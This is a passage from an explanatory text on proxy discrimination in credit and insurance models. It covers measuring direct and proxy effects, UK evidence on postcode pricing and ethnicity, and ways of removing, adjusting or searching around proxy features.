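A developer who has built a feature usually wants to know how much of that feature's effect is a proxy effect. Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, answer this by letting the features enter the score twice:

score(*x*, *x*′) = P(A | *x*′) × P(default | *x*, A) + P(B | *x*′) × P(default | *x*, B)

The first entry, *x*, determines the risks, and the second, *x*′, determines the guess about the applicant's group. When both are the applicant's real features, the result is the ordinary score. Changing a feature only in *x* gives its *direct effect*, and changing it only in *x*′ gives its *proxy effect*.

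In the halfway example, moving an applicant from South to North raises the score from 9.3% to 14%. Changing only *x* raises it to 12.3%, a direct effect of 3 points, and changing *x*′ as well adds a proxy effect of 1.7 points. In Case 1 the whole increase of 3.3 points is a proxy effect, and in Case 2 the whole increase of 6 points is a direct effect.

With two groups, the proxy effect is the change in the probability of being in group A multiplied by the difference in risk between the groups (here 33 points × 5 points). Even a feature that strongly reveals group membership therefore has no proxy effect if the groups have equal risk for the target. This is one reason that proxy capacity alone can't show whether a model treats people unequally.

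The order of the changes affects the split between direct and proxy effects when group and area interact. In the variant, changing *x* first gives a direct effect of 2.7 points and a proxy effect of 3.3, but changing *x*′ first gives 6 and 0. For finite changes like this, Abootalebi and colleagues move both entries together in many small steps and add up the contributions. If risks and group shares change evenly along the way, this gives 4.3 points direct and 1.7 proxy, so the method detects the proxy effect that PD misses.

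The researchers tested the metric on two insurance datasets, with gender as the protected attribute. In the first, which covered 100,000 motor policies, women's expected claims were about 33% lower than those of comparable men, but age was only weakly related to gender, and the proxy effect was much smaller than the direct effect. When the researchers simulated data in which age was about ten times as strongly related to gender, the proxy effect grew about tenfold but remained smaller than the direct effect.

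The second dataset had 11 anonymised categorical features. For 1,000 policyholders, the researchers changed one category at a time. The median direct effect was 9.6% of the average premium, and the median proxy effect was 0.24%. One influential category lowered expected claims and was more common among women, who had slightly more claims than comparable men. Its proxy effect therefore partly offset its direct effect and narrowed price differences, so removing every proxy effect would have widened them in that instance.

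Abootalebi and colleagues consider these small effects useful to the insurers, who can avoid costly pricing changes, but warn against generalising from them. Both results concern gender, whereas Lindholm and colleagues, using PD, found substantial proxy effects for one ethnic group.

In simple cases, the older check of adding the group column and seeing how a feature's weight changes gives the same split, including the 1.7 points in the halfway example. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) connects this approach with the method Colorado's insurance regulator uses. It also notes that the Federal Trade Commission used the same logic in 2007 to investigate whether credit-based insurance scores acted as proxies for race and neighbourhood income.

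### Tracing a gap to one feature

To find which feature to change when a model has a large approval gap, its builder can delete a feature, retrain the model and measure how much the gap shrinks. This works well when features are unrelated but badly when they contain much of the same information.

Suppose the two-area lender uses both the target-encoded postcode and the distance to its branch, which also separates North from South perfectly. If it deletes only the postcode, the new model uses the distance, refuses the same people and has the same 50-point gap. If it deletes only the distance, the model uses the postcode, with the same result. Either test alone makes the deleted feature look harmless. The gap disappears only if the lender deletes both, because everyone then gets the overall default rate, which doesn't exceed 12% in either case.

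Features can also fail in the opposite way. The two yes/no questions described earlier reveal group membership only when their answers are combined. If a lender in Case 1 uses only these answers, it refuses everyone whose two answers agree, which is 90% of group A and 10% of group B. Deleting either answer closes the entire 80-point gap in refusal rates, so each feature seems to cause all of it.

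| Approval gap, in percentage points | Postcode and distance | Two yes/no answers |
|---|---|---|
| With both features | 50 | 80 |
| With either one alone | 50 | 0 |
| Lost by deleting one | 0 | 80 |
| Shapley value of each | 25 | 40 |

The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages these answers. One adds the features to the model in every possible order and averages how much the gap changes when each feature is added. The postcode adds 50 points if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is 25. Shapley values always add up to the whole gap, which the other two methods don't guarantee.

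How the points are divided among features depends on which columns are in the table. If the lender adds a third feature that identifies the area, such as travel time to the branch, each of the three gets 16.7 points. A developer could make any feature look minor by including several versions of it. Treating all the features calculated from the same source, here the address, as one item prevents this, because that item gets the full 50 points however many columns it has.

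Faster methods change the trained model's inputs without retraining it, for instance by giving everyone the same postcode and measuring how the gap changes. The results may not hold for another model, because two equally accurate models can rely on overlapping features to different degrees. If one relies entirely on postcode and another entirely on distance, the method would attribute the gap to a different feature in each. Such methods can still explain how an existing model reached its decisions, but a builder who is deciding whether to drop a feature should retrain without it.

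The same problem affects attempts to trace PD to individual features. Lindholm and colleagues define two contributions for each feature, one for how much of the departure it explains alone and one for how much disappears when its own information is averaged out. For postcode and distance in Case 1, the first is 1 and the second is 0 for both features. The 2026 paper therefore also uses Shapley values that account for the correlations between features.

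Tracing PD and tracing the approval gap lead to different conclusions about the two-area lender. Location accounts for the whole 50-point approval gap in both cases, but it accounts for PD only in Case 1, where PD is 1. Case 2 has no proxy effect to trace, so a lender that wants a smaller gap there has to argue about the consequences of using an accurate feature.

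## Postcodes and car insurance prices in England and Wales

British car insurers set prices partly by postcode, and drivers pay more in areas where many residents belong to ethnic minorities. Consumer groups and insurers disagree about why. If theft and heavy traffic explain the higher prices, everyone who lives in such an area is a higher risk, as in Case 2 of the lending example. If postcode predicts claims only because it reveals ethnicity, it is a proxy, as in Case 1. Insurers don't record ethnicity, so both sides argue from indirect evidence.

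### The "ethnicity penalty"

In 2022 the charity Citizens Advice reported that drivers were paying an "ethnicity penalty". A consultancy collected 649 online quotes for the charity, using six invented customers in eight postcodes and keeping most details the same, such as the car, job and no-claims history. Quotes were at least £280 a year higher in postcodes where more than half the residents belonged to ethnic minorities than in largely white postcodes. Citizens Advice chose £280 as a cautious figure, and the gap was wider in postcodes with a larger ethnic-minority share.

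Some of the invented customers had names associated with particular ethnic groups, but the names had little effect on price. The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *Things that are not quite as they are said to be* that Citizens Advice had therefore found differences between areas, not ethnic bias. The result makes it unlikely that insurers were pricing by name, but a postcode can act as a proxy for ethnicity whatever the customer's name is.

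Citizens Advice accepted that everyone in a postcode pays that postcode's prices. By its count, 26% of people from ethnic minorities in England lived in affected areas, compared with 2% of white people. White people made up almost a third of the residents it counted there, and they paid the higher prices too, as the members of group B in North would.

The charity also said that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not account for the gap, but eight postcodes are too few to separate the effect of ethnic make-up from those of these four factors.

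Citizens Advice also used data from people who had asked for help with debt and reported what they paid for car insurance. *Discriminatory Pricing* (Hann, Lynn and colleagues, 2023) estimated that clients from ethnic minorities paid £864 a year and white clients £616, after adjusting for age, gender and income. *Popping the Bonnet* (Citizens Advice, 2024) repeated the analysis with 20,495 clients, adjusted for disability as well, and found a gap of £307.

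None of these regressions included claims or location. The 2023 regression explained only about a fifth of the variation in what clients paid, because it left out most of what determines a premium, such as the car, the driving record and the address. An omitted factor distorts the measured gap only if it differs between ethnic groups, and address clearly does. But someone who suspects that postcode is a proxy for ethnicity has good reason not to adjust for it, because that would remove the effect they want to measure.

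### Larger quote studies

Evans and Davies (2024), at the University of Bristol, found that insurance cost about 20% more, or £180 a year, in more ethnically diverse areas. The gap remained when they compared only areas with broadly similar levels of crime, collisions and deprivation. According to Deegan (2025), in *Driving Change*, the Bristol researchers obtained over 1,000 quotes for a single 40-year-old woman with a five-year-old hatchback and changed only her address.

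BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, ran a similar analysis of 6,000 addresses, as Zafar reports in *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance*. Quotes averaged 33% more in the most diverse parts of England than in the least diverse. For a 30-year-old teacher with a Ford Fiesta, the average was £1,975 in Princes End, near Birmingham, and £2,796 in nearby Great Bridge, which has similar scores for crime and road accidents but a larger ethnic-minority population.

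The Association of British Insurers (ABI), the insurers' trade body, says that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode pay the same price if everything else about them is equal. It attributes price differences between areas partly to each area's claims history. Besides crime and accident rates, road layout, traffic density, the types of vehicle in the area and local repair prices affect how often people claim and how much each claim costs. The quote studies had no data on claims.

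An area's claims history is in effect a target-encoded postcode, so it can be accurate and still be a proxy, as in Case 1.

Insurers' anti-fraud systems can also raise quotes for invented customers, either because the details don't match a real person or because someone enters them repeatedly with only the address changed. This could inflate the quotes in general, but it would explain a gap between areas only if the systems reacted more strongly in diverse areas.

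### The regulator's study

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, had the claims data that the other researchers lacked. In December 2025 it published *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by Barakov, Barrett and four colleagues on its staff. They started with 12.6 million records of policies from 2019 to early 2024, supplied by insurers with 57% of the market, and kept 6.1 million after cleaning. They used each policyholder's postcode to find the ethnic make-up of the surrounding census area, which typically has 1,000 to 3,000 residents.

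The key column was the *expected claims cost*, the insurer's own estimate of what it would pay in claims on a policy. Average premiums rose with an area's ethnic-minority share, but so did expected claims costs. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much of the price difference remained among policies with the same expected cost. The regression also controlled for the customer's age group, whether the area was urban, the insurer and type of policy, how long the customer had held the policy and whether it renewed automatically. A separate term for each area accounted for other local differences.

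The regression explained about 83% of the variation in premiums (in logarithms). The FCA illustrated the results with seven places, including these:

| Place | Ethnic-minority share | Average premium | Premium implied for an otherwise similar all-white area | Unexplained difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £530 | £13 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £743 | £24 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £599 | £28 |

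Without the adjustments, the gap for Luton was almost £300.

The £28 may be too low. The main terms of the regression, from Barakov and colleagues' *Annexes for Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity*, are:

log(premium) = 0.832 × log(expected claims cost) + 0.178 × (ethnic-minority share) + other terms

With a share of 43%, the second term is 0.178 × 0.43, or 0.077, which adds about 8% to the price. That is £46 of Luton's £627. Barakov and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at £28. Replacing it with £46 wouldn't change their main finding, because £46 is still less than a sixth of the original gap.

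### What expected claims cost can hide

The insurers' models of expected claims cost use area characteristics. If postcode acts as a proxy for ethnicity in those models, the proxy effect is part of the expected cost, so adjusting for expected cost removes it from the results.

Suppose an insurer covers the people in the two-area example, the default rates are yearly claim rates, and each claim costs £5,000. The insurer expects to pay £700 per driver in North and £533 in South in Case 1, and £700 and £400 in Case 2. If it charges everyone the expected cost plus £100, a regression like the FCA's would show no unexplained gap in either case. Yet in Case 1, group B drivers in North pay £800, although their claims average £500. A price based on the group-averaged score would be £700 in both areas.

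The FCA's method can therefore detect only some kinds of unfair pricing. It would detect insurers charging more in diverse areas than their own cost estimates justify, for instance by taking higher profit margins there. Citizens Advice had asked the regulator to check whether margins varied with an area's ethnic make-up, and the small unexplained differences are fairly reassuring on that point. But Barakov and colleagues had no data on operating costs, so they couldn't measure margins directly.

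Barakov and colleagues also tested whether insurers overestimate risk in diverse areas, by comparing expected claims costs with the amounts insurers had actually paid. On average, recorded costs were £124 per policy below expected costs. This shortfall was about the same in pounds whatever an area's ethnic make-up, except in the most diverse tenth of areas, where it was slightly larger. As a percentage of expected cost, it shrank as the ethnic-minority share rose. This is evidence against the models exaggerating risk in diverse areas.

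The claims data limit this evidence, because 53% of the values for actual claims cost were missing or zero. The researchers said this was why they didn't run the main regression on actual claims. Zeros alone needn't be an obstacle, since most drivers don't claim in a given year and insurers fit their own models to such data. A more serious problem was that the researchers couldn't tell a driver without a claim from a late or missing record. If missing records were more common in some areas than others, the comparison between expected and actual costs would be misleading.

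Leaving out the zeros reversed the pattern, and actual costs rose faster than expected costs as the ethnic-minority share increased. But those figures no longer reflect how often people claim, so they suggest that individual claims are larger in diverse areas without showing what the average driver there costs.

Even complete claims data would not have settled the dispute. One driver's claims in one year are mostly luck, so adjusting for them would remove little of the difference in risk and could leave a large unexplained gap even if every price were right. Averaging claims over many drivers in an area would solve that problem and show whether the insurers' estimates were accurate. Distinguishing Case 1 from Case 2 would also require knowing the ethnicity of at least a large sample of drivers.

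### Areas and people

Barakov and colleagues assigned each policyholder the ethnic make-up of their area, so their results can't show whether a driver from an ethnic minority pays more than a white neighbour. Using these figures to test whether postcode is a proxy for ethnicity would also be circular. Luton's £300 is a difference between areas and the £307 from the debt clients is a difference between people, so their similarity is a coincidence.

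The sample also leaves some people out. Based on the make-up of their areas, about 12.4% of the policyholders belonged to ethnic minorities, compared with 18.3% in the census. Lower car ownership could explain part of the difference, and the researchers didn't think it was large enough to affect their main findings. But they removed cancelled policies, and the data don't include people who saw a quote and decided not to drive. Hann and colleagues report a poll of 6,000 adults in which people from ethnic minorities were three times as likely as white people to have cancelled their car insurance in the past year. The drivers most affected by high prices may therefore be the least likely to appear in the study.

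The FCA researchers describe their analysis as "descriptive and not causal". They adjusted for differences in claims costs without investigating the causes of those differences. They had hoped to include crime, accidents and deprivation in the regression, but the data were missing for many areas and added little where they were available. In separate charts, expected claims costs rose strongly with the number of reported crimes and the share of people on low incomes.

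### Conclusions and responses

In *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity*, Graeme Reynolds, the FCA's interim director of insurance, gave the regulator's view that price differences are "overwhelmingly explained by the differences in risk between different areas". He suggested that the rest might come from how insurers share out fixed costs, from higher prices where they are less sure of the risk, or from factors outside the model, such as motoring convictions. In his view, making insurance cheaper in diverse areas comes down to reducing claims costs there. His conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports, because the regression adjusted for insurers' estimates of risk and the check against actual claims was incomplete.

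The result is nonetheless a challenge to Citizens Advice, which had suggested in its policy proposals that a firm could look for discrimination by checking whether claims rates and costs to serve explain its price differences. The FCA ran much the same check across more than half the market, and most of the gap disappeared.

Hann and colleagues had argued that insurers must justify their pricing under the British test for indirect discrimination. The FCA's findings help insurers do so, but they don't show whether insurers could price almost as accurately in a less unequal way.

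Before the study came out, the insurance ethics consultant Duncan Minty had criticised the FCA for not delivering on an assurance that it could get inside insurers' models. The study didn't provide that access either, since Barakov and colleagues had the models' predictions for each policy but not the full algorithms or the full list of risk factors.

The government set up the Motor Insurance Taskforce in 2024, partly because of rising costs for ethnic-minority drivers. The taskforce published its final report in the same month as the FCA's study. According to the law firm Weightmans (*Motor Insurance Taskforce published its final report*), the taskforce proposed no direct action on prices and pointed to the FCA's work instead.

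Fair By Design, a campaign against extra costs for people in poverty, accepts that insurers should price by risk but thinks the current approach ignores social fairness. Its director, Deegan, calls for anonymised claims data by area, independent audits of pricing, and discounts for people on low incomes in high-risk areas, which a levy on other drivers could help fund. A more recent study by the campaign and the University of Bristol found that low-income motorists still pay an average of £224 a year more than well-off drivers, partly because of where they live, according to Insurance Post's *Poverty premium adds £224 to motor insurance costs*. That figure compares drivers by income, so it doesn't measure an ethnic gap.

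## Removing, adjusting or keeping a proxy feature

A lender that has found a proxy can delete it, change it, change how the model uses it, or keep it and defend it. The lender with two areas refuses everyone in North at its 12% cutoff, so its adverse impact ratio is 0.29 whether default depends on group (Case 1) or area (Case 2).

### Removing the feature

To remove a proxy, the lender deletes the column and every other feature built from the same source, retrains the model, and repeats its tests of the features and decisions. Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed at US lenders said their main way of reducing bias was a simpler version, *drop-one analysis*, in which they delete one feature at a time and retrain. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) measures the effect of a deletion as the fairness score without the feature minus the score with it. A negative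 value means that deleting the feature widens the gap.

Drop-one analysis works poorly when features overlap, as the postcode and the distance to the branch do. One engineer told Black and colleagues that the analysis was "an old school method" that no longer works.

In Case 1, full removal gives everyone a score of 12%. Nobody exceeds the cutoff, so the lender approves everyone, and the default rate among approved applicants rises from 10.7% to 12%. The group-averaged score is also 12% for everyone, so the two treatments lead to the same decisions.

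In Case 2, removing the feature gives everyone a score of 10.4%. The lender again approves everyone, but the default rate among approved applicants rises from 8% to 10.4%, because it now lends to 4,000 people in North, 14% of whom default. If the cutoff were 10% instead of 12%, removing the feature would make the lender refuse everyone, including the people in South it used to approve.

Frank Fagan argues in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* that a company should remove a proxy whenever doing so doesn't reduce accuracy. Where removal would reduce accuracy a little, he suggests that lawmakers could eventually cap how much proxy power a model may have. His first rule is hard to argue with, but it doesn't help in Case 1, where the postcode improves predictions, but only by revealing the group. The argument for removing it there has to rest on why it improves predictions.

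### Replacing it with a direct measure of the risk

Sometimes a proxy predicts default because it is related to something the lender could measure. Suppose the only difference between the areas in Case 2 is that 50% of applicants in North and 80% in South have repaid an earlier loan. The default rate is 4% among people who have repaid one and 24% among everyone else, which gives the same default rates as before, 14% in North and 8% in South.

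If the lender replaces the area's default rate with each applicant's own record, it approves 6,800 people instead of 6,000, and only 4% of them default. It approves 56% of group A and 71% of group B, so the adverse impact ratio rises from 0.29 to 0.79. The lender can check the replacement by putting both columns in the model. If the area no longer predicts default among people with the same record, the lender can drop it without losing accuracy.

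This is the best treatment when it is available, but often it isn't, as in Case 1 if the lender can't observe whether an applicant's relatives would help after a job loss. The new measure can also disadvantage another group. People who have never borrowed have not repaid a loan, so this lender would refuse them along with people who defaulted. Recent immigrants are more likely to have never borrowed.

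In Fagan's divorce example, the bank replaces changes of surname and joint bank accounts with military service, which is unrelated to marital status and predicts default just as well. The example can't work exactly as described, because Fagan also supposes that marital status accounts for all the variation in default risk, and two columns that each fully account for the same variation must be related. A realistic replacement would either predict a different part of the risk or measure whatever makes divorced people default more often, in which case it would still be related to divorce.

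### Coarsening or capping it

If only some values of a feature reveal a protected characteristic, the lender can merge or trim them. Sharma's example is length of credit history. A 30-year history shows that an applicant is at least in their late forties, while a history recorded as "10 years or more" shows much less about age. Short histories still pick out young people after this trimming.

With only two areas, merging them is the same as removal. Suppose instead that the lender's 10,000 applicants live in four districts of equal size:

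| District | Default rate | Group A's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 3 | 11% | 25% |
| 4 | 15% | 40% |

With a default-rate cutoff of 12%, the lender refuses only applicants from district 4 and has an adverse impact ratio of 0.62. If it merges districts 3 and 4, the highest share of group A in any value of the feature falls from 40% to 32.5%, so the feature reveals less about group membership. But the merged district has a default rate of 13%, so the lender refuses everyone in both districts, and the ratio falls to 0.32. Merging districts 2 and 3 instead changes no decisions and leaves the highest share of group A at 40%.

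Coarsening suits prices better than yes/no decisions because merging two classes changes a price slightly but can reverse a decision. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026) studies price coarsening in an invented motor insurance portfolio with eight price levels and three protected groups. It compares three ways of merging neighbouring levels by how much the remaining classes reveal about protected group membership and how far prices depart from risk. Merging price classes makes safer customers pay part of the cost of insuring riskier ones.

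### Subtracting the part that group membership predicts

Correlation removal regresses the feature on the protected attribute and keeps only what the regression can't predict. Statisticians call this remainder the *residual*:

feature = *a* + *b* × (1 for group A, 0 for group B) + residual

Suppose the feature is 1 for North and 0 for South. On average it is 0.8 in group A and 0.3 in group B, so *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.5. The residuals are:

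| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| South | −0.8 | −0.3 |

The residual averages zero in both groups, so its correlation with group is zero. But as with the adjusted working hours, each value occurs in only one group, so a decision tree can identify everyone's group exactly.

A linear regression can't use this. In Case 1 it gives the residual no weight and scores everyone at 12%. In Case 2 it adds 6 percentage points of risk for each unit of the residual. In North, members of group A then score 11.6% and members of group B 14.6%, although both default 14% of the time. The lender approves the members of group A and refuses those of group B, so it has closed the old gap by treating neighbours with the same risk differently because of their group. It also needs to know every applicant's group to calculate the residual.

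*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) applies this method to insurance and assumes that the link between attribute and feature is linear. Lin and Booth developed a version for data without group labels. They estimate each person's group probabilities from the other columns, regress all the features on those probabilities, and train the model on the residuals. They also derive formulas for how much predictive power the model loses. If the two-area lender had only the area to estimate from, the area and the estimated probability would be perfectly correlated and every residual would be zero, which would have the same effect as removing the area.

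### Adjusting it with a learned correction

Sharma's *feature adjuster* changes each person's value by an amount that depends on their other features:

adjusted value = original value + *g*(the person's other features)

The function *g* is a small model, either a neural network or a set of boosted decision trees. Its inputs are the features that passed the proxy test one by one. During training, an algorithm adjusts *g* to make this loss as small as possible:

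loss = *M*² + λ × (average squared correction)

*M* approximates the highest share of the group in any region of the adjusted feature, which is the quantity Sharma's proxy test measures. The second term penalizes large corrections, and the developer chooses the penalty's strength, λ.

The exact highest share is awkward to minimise because it jumps whenever a person crosses from one region to the next. Sharma therefore counts each person partly in several regions, with more weight on the nearest, and replaces the maximum with a smooth formula:

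*M* = τ × log(sum over regions of exp(group share in region / τ))

The smaller the constant τ, the closer *M* gets to the true maximum. Training the adjuster requires group labels, but applying it doesn't.

Sharma tried this on 2018 census data for California, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The proxy was educational attainment, and the group was people whose race is recorded as "some other race", who are 11.7% of the sample but over 29% of people without a high-school diploma. These are the results with the neural network. The accuracy column shows the gain in AUC over a model without the feature.

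| Version of the feature | Highest group share | Gain in AUC over removal | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.294 | 0.0102 | 100% |
| Random noise added | 0.256 | 0.0011 | 11% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.0091 | 89% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 0.161 | 0.0079 | 77% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 0.140 | 0.0052 | 51% |
| Removed | 0.114 | 0 | 0% |

The adjuster kept between 51% and 89% of the accuracy that removal loses, and it did much better than noise. However, the whole feature added only 0.01 to AUC. In artificial data with a more valuable proxy, the adjusted feature kept 68% to 90% of the gain. Both experiments concern how much one column reveals, so they don't establish whether gaps in decisions would narrow.

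The main objection is that the correction relies on features that jointly reveal the group. The adjuster has no group label for a new applicant, so it can shift members of the group differently from others only if the other features reveal their membership. Sharma acknowledges this reliance and built the artificial data so that two of the other columns were jointly linked to the group.

Suppose the two-area lender also has the answers to the two yes/no questions, which agree for 90% of group A and 10% of group B. A correction meant for group A but based on matching answers would reach the 1,440 members in North whose answers agree and miss the 160 whose answers differ. It would also reach 240 members of group B. Whether someone's postcode counts against them would partly depend on their answers to questions that have nothing to do with repayment.

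A flexible enough lending model could also undo the adjustment. The correction is a fixed function of the other features, which the model receives too, so it could work out the correction, subtract it and recover the original column. This may be part of why the adjusted feature kept so much accuracy, and it makes the comparison with random noise less impressive, because no other column can help a model undo noise. The columns together contain as much information about group as before, so a lender that uses the adjuster should repeat the joint test on the whole table as well as testing the adjusted column.

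### Training with the attribute and averaging over groups

The group-averaged score keeps the feature but changes how the model uses it. The lender includes the group column in training, and that column captures the differences between groups, so the postcode no longer has to serve as a proxy for them. The lender needs group labels for its training data but not for new applicants. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* traces the idea to Pope and Sydnor in 2011.

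The group-averaged score is closely related to subtraction. In Case 2, both start from the same regression, in which living in North adds 6 points of risk within each group. Subtraction applies the 6 points to the residual, while the group-averaged score applies them to the original column, so nobody's score changes. The lender's approved applicants still default 8% of the time, and its adverse impact ratio stays at 0.29. A lender that wants a higher ratio in Case 2 needs a different treatment, and the obvious first choice is the direct measure of repayment.

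The method also depends on having the right columns. Johnson, Foster and Stine (2016), in *Impartial Predictive Modeling and the Use of Proxy Variables*, argue that fairness can be defined precisely only when every relevant column is observed. If the lender in Case 2 had no area column, group A would seem 3 points riskier than group B, although the difference comes entirely from where people live. The group column would then be a proxy for area, and averaging over it would treat a real difference in risk as a group effect.

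Reliable group labels can also be hard to get. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) extends the approach to labels altered to protect privacy. If a fifth of the labels in Case 1 were switched at random, the people labelled A would have a default rate of 15% instead of 20%, because half of them would really belong to group B. A model fitted to these labels without correction would underestimate the group difference, and the postcode would capture part of the remainder. Someone who knows the rate of switching can correct for it.

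### Constraining the training

Developers can also limit inequality during training. They can set the algorithm to maximise accuracy while keeping the gap in approval rates between groups below a set size. In *adversarial debiasing*, they train a second model to predict people's group from the first model's predictions, and penalise the first model when the second one succeeds. An engineer at one lender told Black and colleagues that methods of this kind were "way more impactful" than drop-one analysis.

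In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) simulated a company that had hired purely on work experience, which favoured men because they averaged 11 years and women 5. They then trained a model to hire men and women at nearly equal rates without giving it anyone's sex, and the model did this by favouring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years' experience, whom the old rule would have hired, were rejected because their hair was short, while some less experienced men with long hair were hired.

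The same thing happened on a smaller scale with real data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large US university. Lipton and colleagues first created bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The constraint then changed 43 students in the test data from admitted to rejected. Five of them were women, all of whom resembled the male applicants on other features.

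Lipton and colleagues prove that separate cutoffs for each group always give at least as good a trade-off between accuracy and equal approval rates. In the admissions data, the constrained model raised the ratio of women's to men's admission rates from 71.4% to at most 77.6%. Separate cutoffs raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% with a loss of less than a percentage point of accuracy. They also kept applicants within each group in order of merit. But separate cutoffs explicitly use each person's group, which US credit law forbids.

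Fairness constraints also give people who construct features a bad incentive. Adding a column that predicts race but has nothing to do with repayment improves the model's results, because it gives the algorithm another way to meet the constraint. Anyone who builds features for a constrained model needs a rule that each feature must be plausibly connected to the target.

### Searching for an equally accurate model with smaller gaps

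Two equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people. Lawyers and computer scientists call a model that performs equally well but has smaller gaps between groups a *less discriminatory algorithm*. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that developers will almost certainly find one with some effort, because a model that falls short of the best possible accuracy has alternatives that perform about as well but give different predictions.

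A search goes like this:

1. Choose the measure of inequality and the lowest acceptable accuracy.
2. Train many models, varying the features, settings, type of model or random starting point.
3. Discard those that aren't accurate enough.
4. Pick the one with the smallest gap on data that played no part in training.
5. Measure its gap again on a further set of data, since the smallest of many measured gaps is partly luck.

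Hays, Laufer and colleagues trained about 4 million models on income, employment and mortgage data for *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025). Among models of the same type trained on the same data, the gap in approval rates between groups often varied by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy varied by less than 5. They drew samples of only 3,000 people and note that good models differ less on larger datasets. A lender with 50,000 loans should expect a narrower range.

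They also give a rule for when to stop. After *t* models, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is at most

1 − ((*t* − 1) / δ + 1)^(−1 / (*t* − 1))

where δ is the risk the lender accepts that the guarantee fails. The next model can't reduce the gap by more than its current size, so multiplying the two gives a ceiling on the expected improvement. With a best gap of 10 points and δ at 5%, the ceiling is 1.1 points after 60 models and 0.1 points after 1,000. The lender stops when the ceiling falls below an amount it chose in advance. The ceiling is cautious, because in the experiments the actual improvement per model had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60. Training a model cost around $0.00004, though larger datasets and models would cost more.

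Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show why results on past data aren't enough to establish that a model is less discriminatory. A rule that approves exactly those past applicants who repaid, and every applicant since, is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap between groups on the new data, but no lender could use it. They propose that a model should count as less discriminatory only if one can reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate in future with a significantly smaller gap. They also prove that finding the best such model is computationally hard in general, but that getting close to it is feasible. For simple linear models, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) developed a method that either finds a less discriminatory alternative or certifies that none exists.

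Retraining with different random settings doesn't help the two-area lender in Case 2. Area is the only feature, so every well-fitted model scores North at 14% and South at 8%, and the lender still refuses everyone in North at its 12% cutoff. The search succeeds only if it includes new features, such as the repayment record. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) also recommends searching across model types, using mortgages as its test case.

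The choice depends largely on how much accuracy a lender will give up. Some firms in Black and colleagues' interviews trained thousands of candidate models and accepted a loss of 1–2%, while others accepted none. Two interviewees thought it inconsistent to refuse any loss, because lenders tolerate a larger decline (one mentioned 2.5% or 5%) before they retrain an ageing model. If lenders accept that decline, it's difficult to see why a smaller one is unacceptable when it reduces a gap between groups.

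### The protected attribute in training

All these treatments need some group labels for testing, but they differ in how else they use them.

| Treatment | Uses group labels to build the model | Uses the applicant's own group to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Remove, replace or coarsen | No | No |
| Subtract the predictable part | Yes | Yes, unless the lender estimates it |
| Learned correction | Yes | No |
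| Group-averaged score | Yes | No |
| Constrained training | Yes | No |
| Search | Only to compare finished models | No |

Subtraction with recorded groups carries the clearest legal risk, since an applicant's race changes their own score. In the United States, it is an open question whether lenders can legally use the three methods that use race or sex in training but ignore the applicant's own when scoring. Many lenders avoid these methods because they think any such use could be direct discrimination. Black and colleagues disagree. Sharma acknowledges that the law is unsettled. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) uses race in this way for mortgages but doesn't address the legal question.

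Lipton and colleagues argue that if the other features reveal the group exactly, a model trained under a fairness constraint can reproduce any rule that uses the group directly, so withholding the group column makes no practical difference. The group-averaged score is easier to defend than this kind of training because it uses the group labels to stop the postcode from standing in for race, and it sets no target approval rate for any group.

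The federal credit rule of 2026 forbids using a neutral feature to advantage or disadvantage a group, so a lender that adjusts a postcode feature to approve more of group A might be breaking it. According to NCLC, the rule also nearly ends for-profit lenders' ability to run credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Because the rule abolished the effects test, lenders have less reason to search for alternatives, except in home loans and in states with their own rules.

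Searching across models carries less risk because the group data are used only after training. Some lenders' legal teams have approved searches that vary the features and settings and then measure the gaps between groups. Another lender lets its developers check models with an automatic bias estimator but limits the number of runs, because someone who ran it 150 times could infer the demographic information.

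### What to record and when to retest

US lenders often write a memo for regulators when they want to use a model with a disparate impact. One of Black and colleagues' interviewees described its contents: the model, its variables and performance, the test results, whether the lender found a viable alternative, and why it didn't adopt one. A feature that someone has constructed needs its own entry, which should cover:

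- the source data, the formula and the dates they cover, including the smoothing constant for a target encoding
- every other feature built from the same source
- the reason for expecting it to predict the target, written before anyone tests it
- the results of the proxy tests, the cut-offs, and where the group labels came from
- the treatments the lender tried, what each did to accuracy and to the gaps, and who made the final choice

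The record should include the encoded values as well as the formula, because a target encoding changes at every retraining even if nobody edits the code. In Case 2, suppose the lender retrains each year on only the previous year's loans. It refused everyone in North last year, so it has no recent borrowers there, and smoothing gives North the overall average, which is South's 8%. The lender then approves everyone in North. A year later, 14% of them have defaulted, so North's value returns to 14% and the lender refuses everyone there again. Group A's approval rate alternates between 20% and 100% from year to year, although neither the formula nor anyone's risk has changed.

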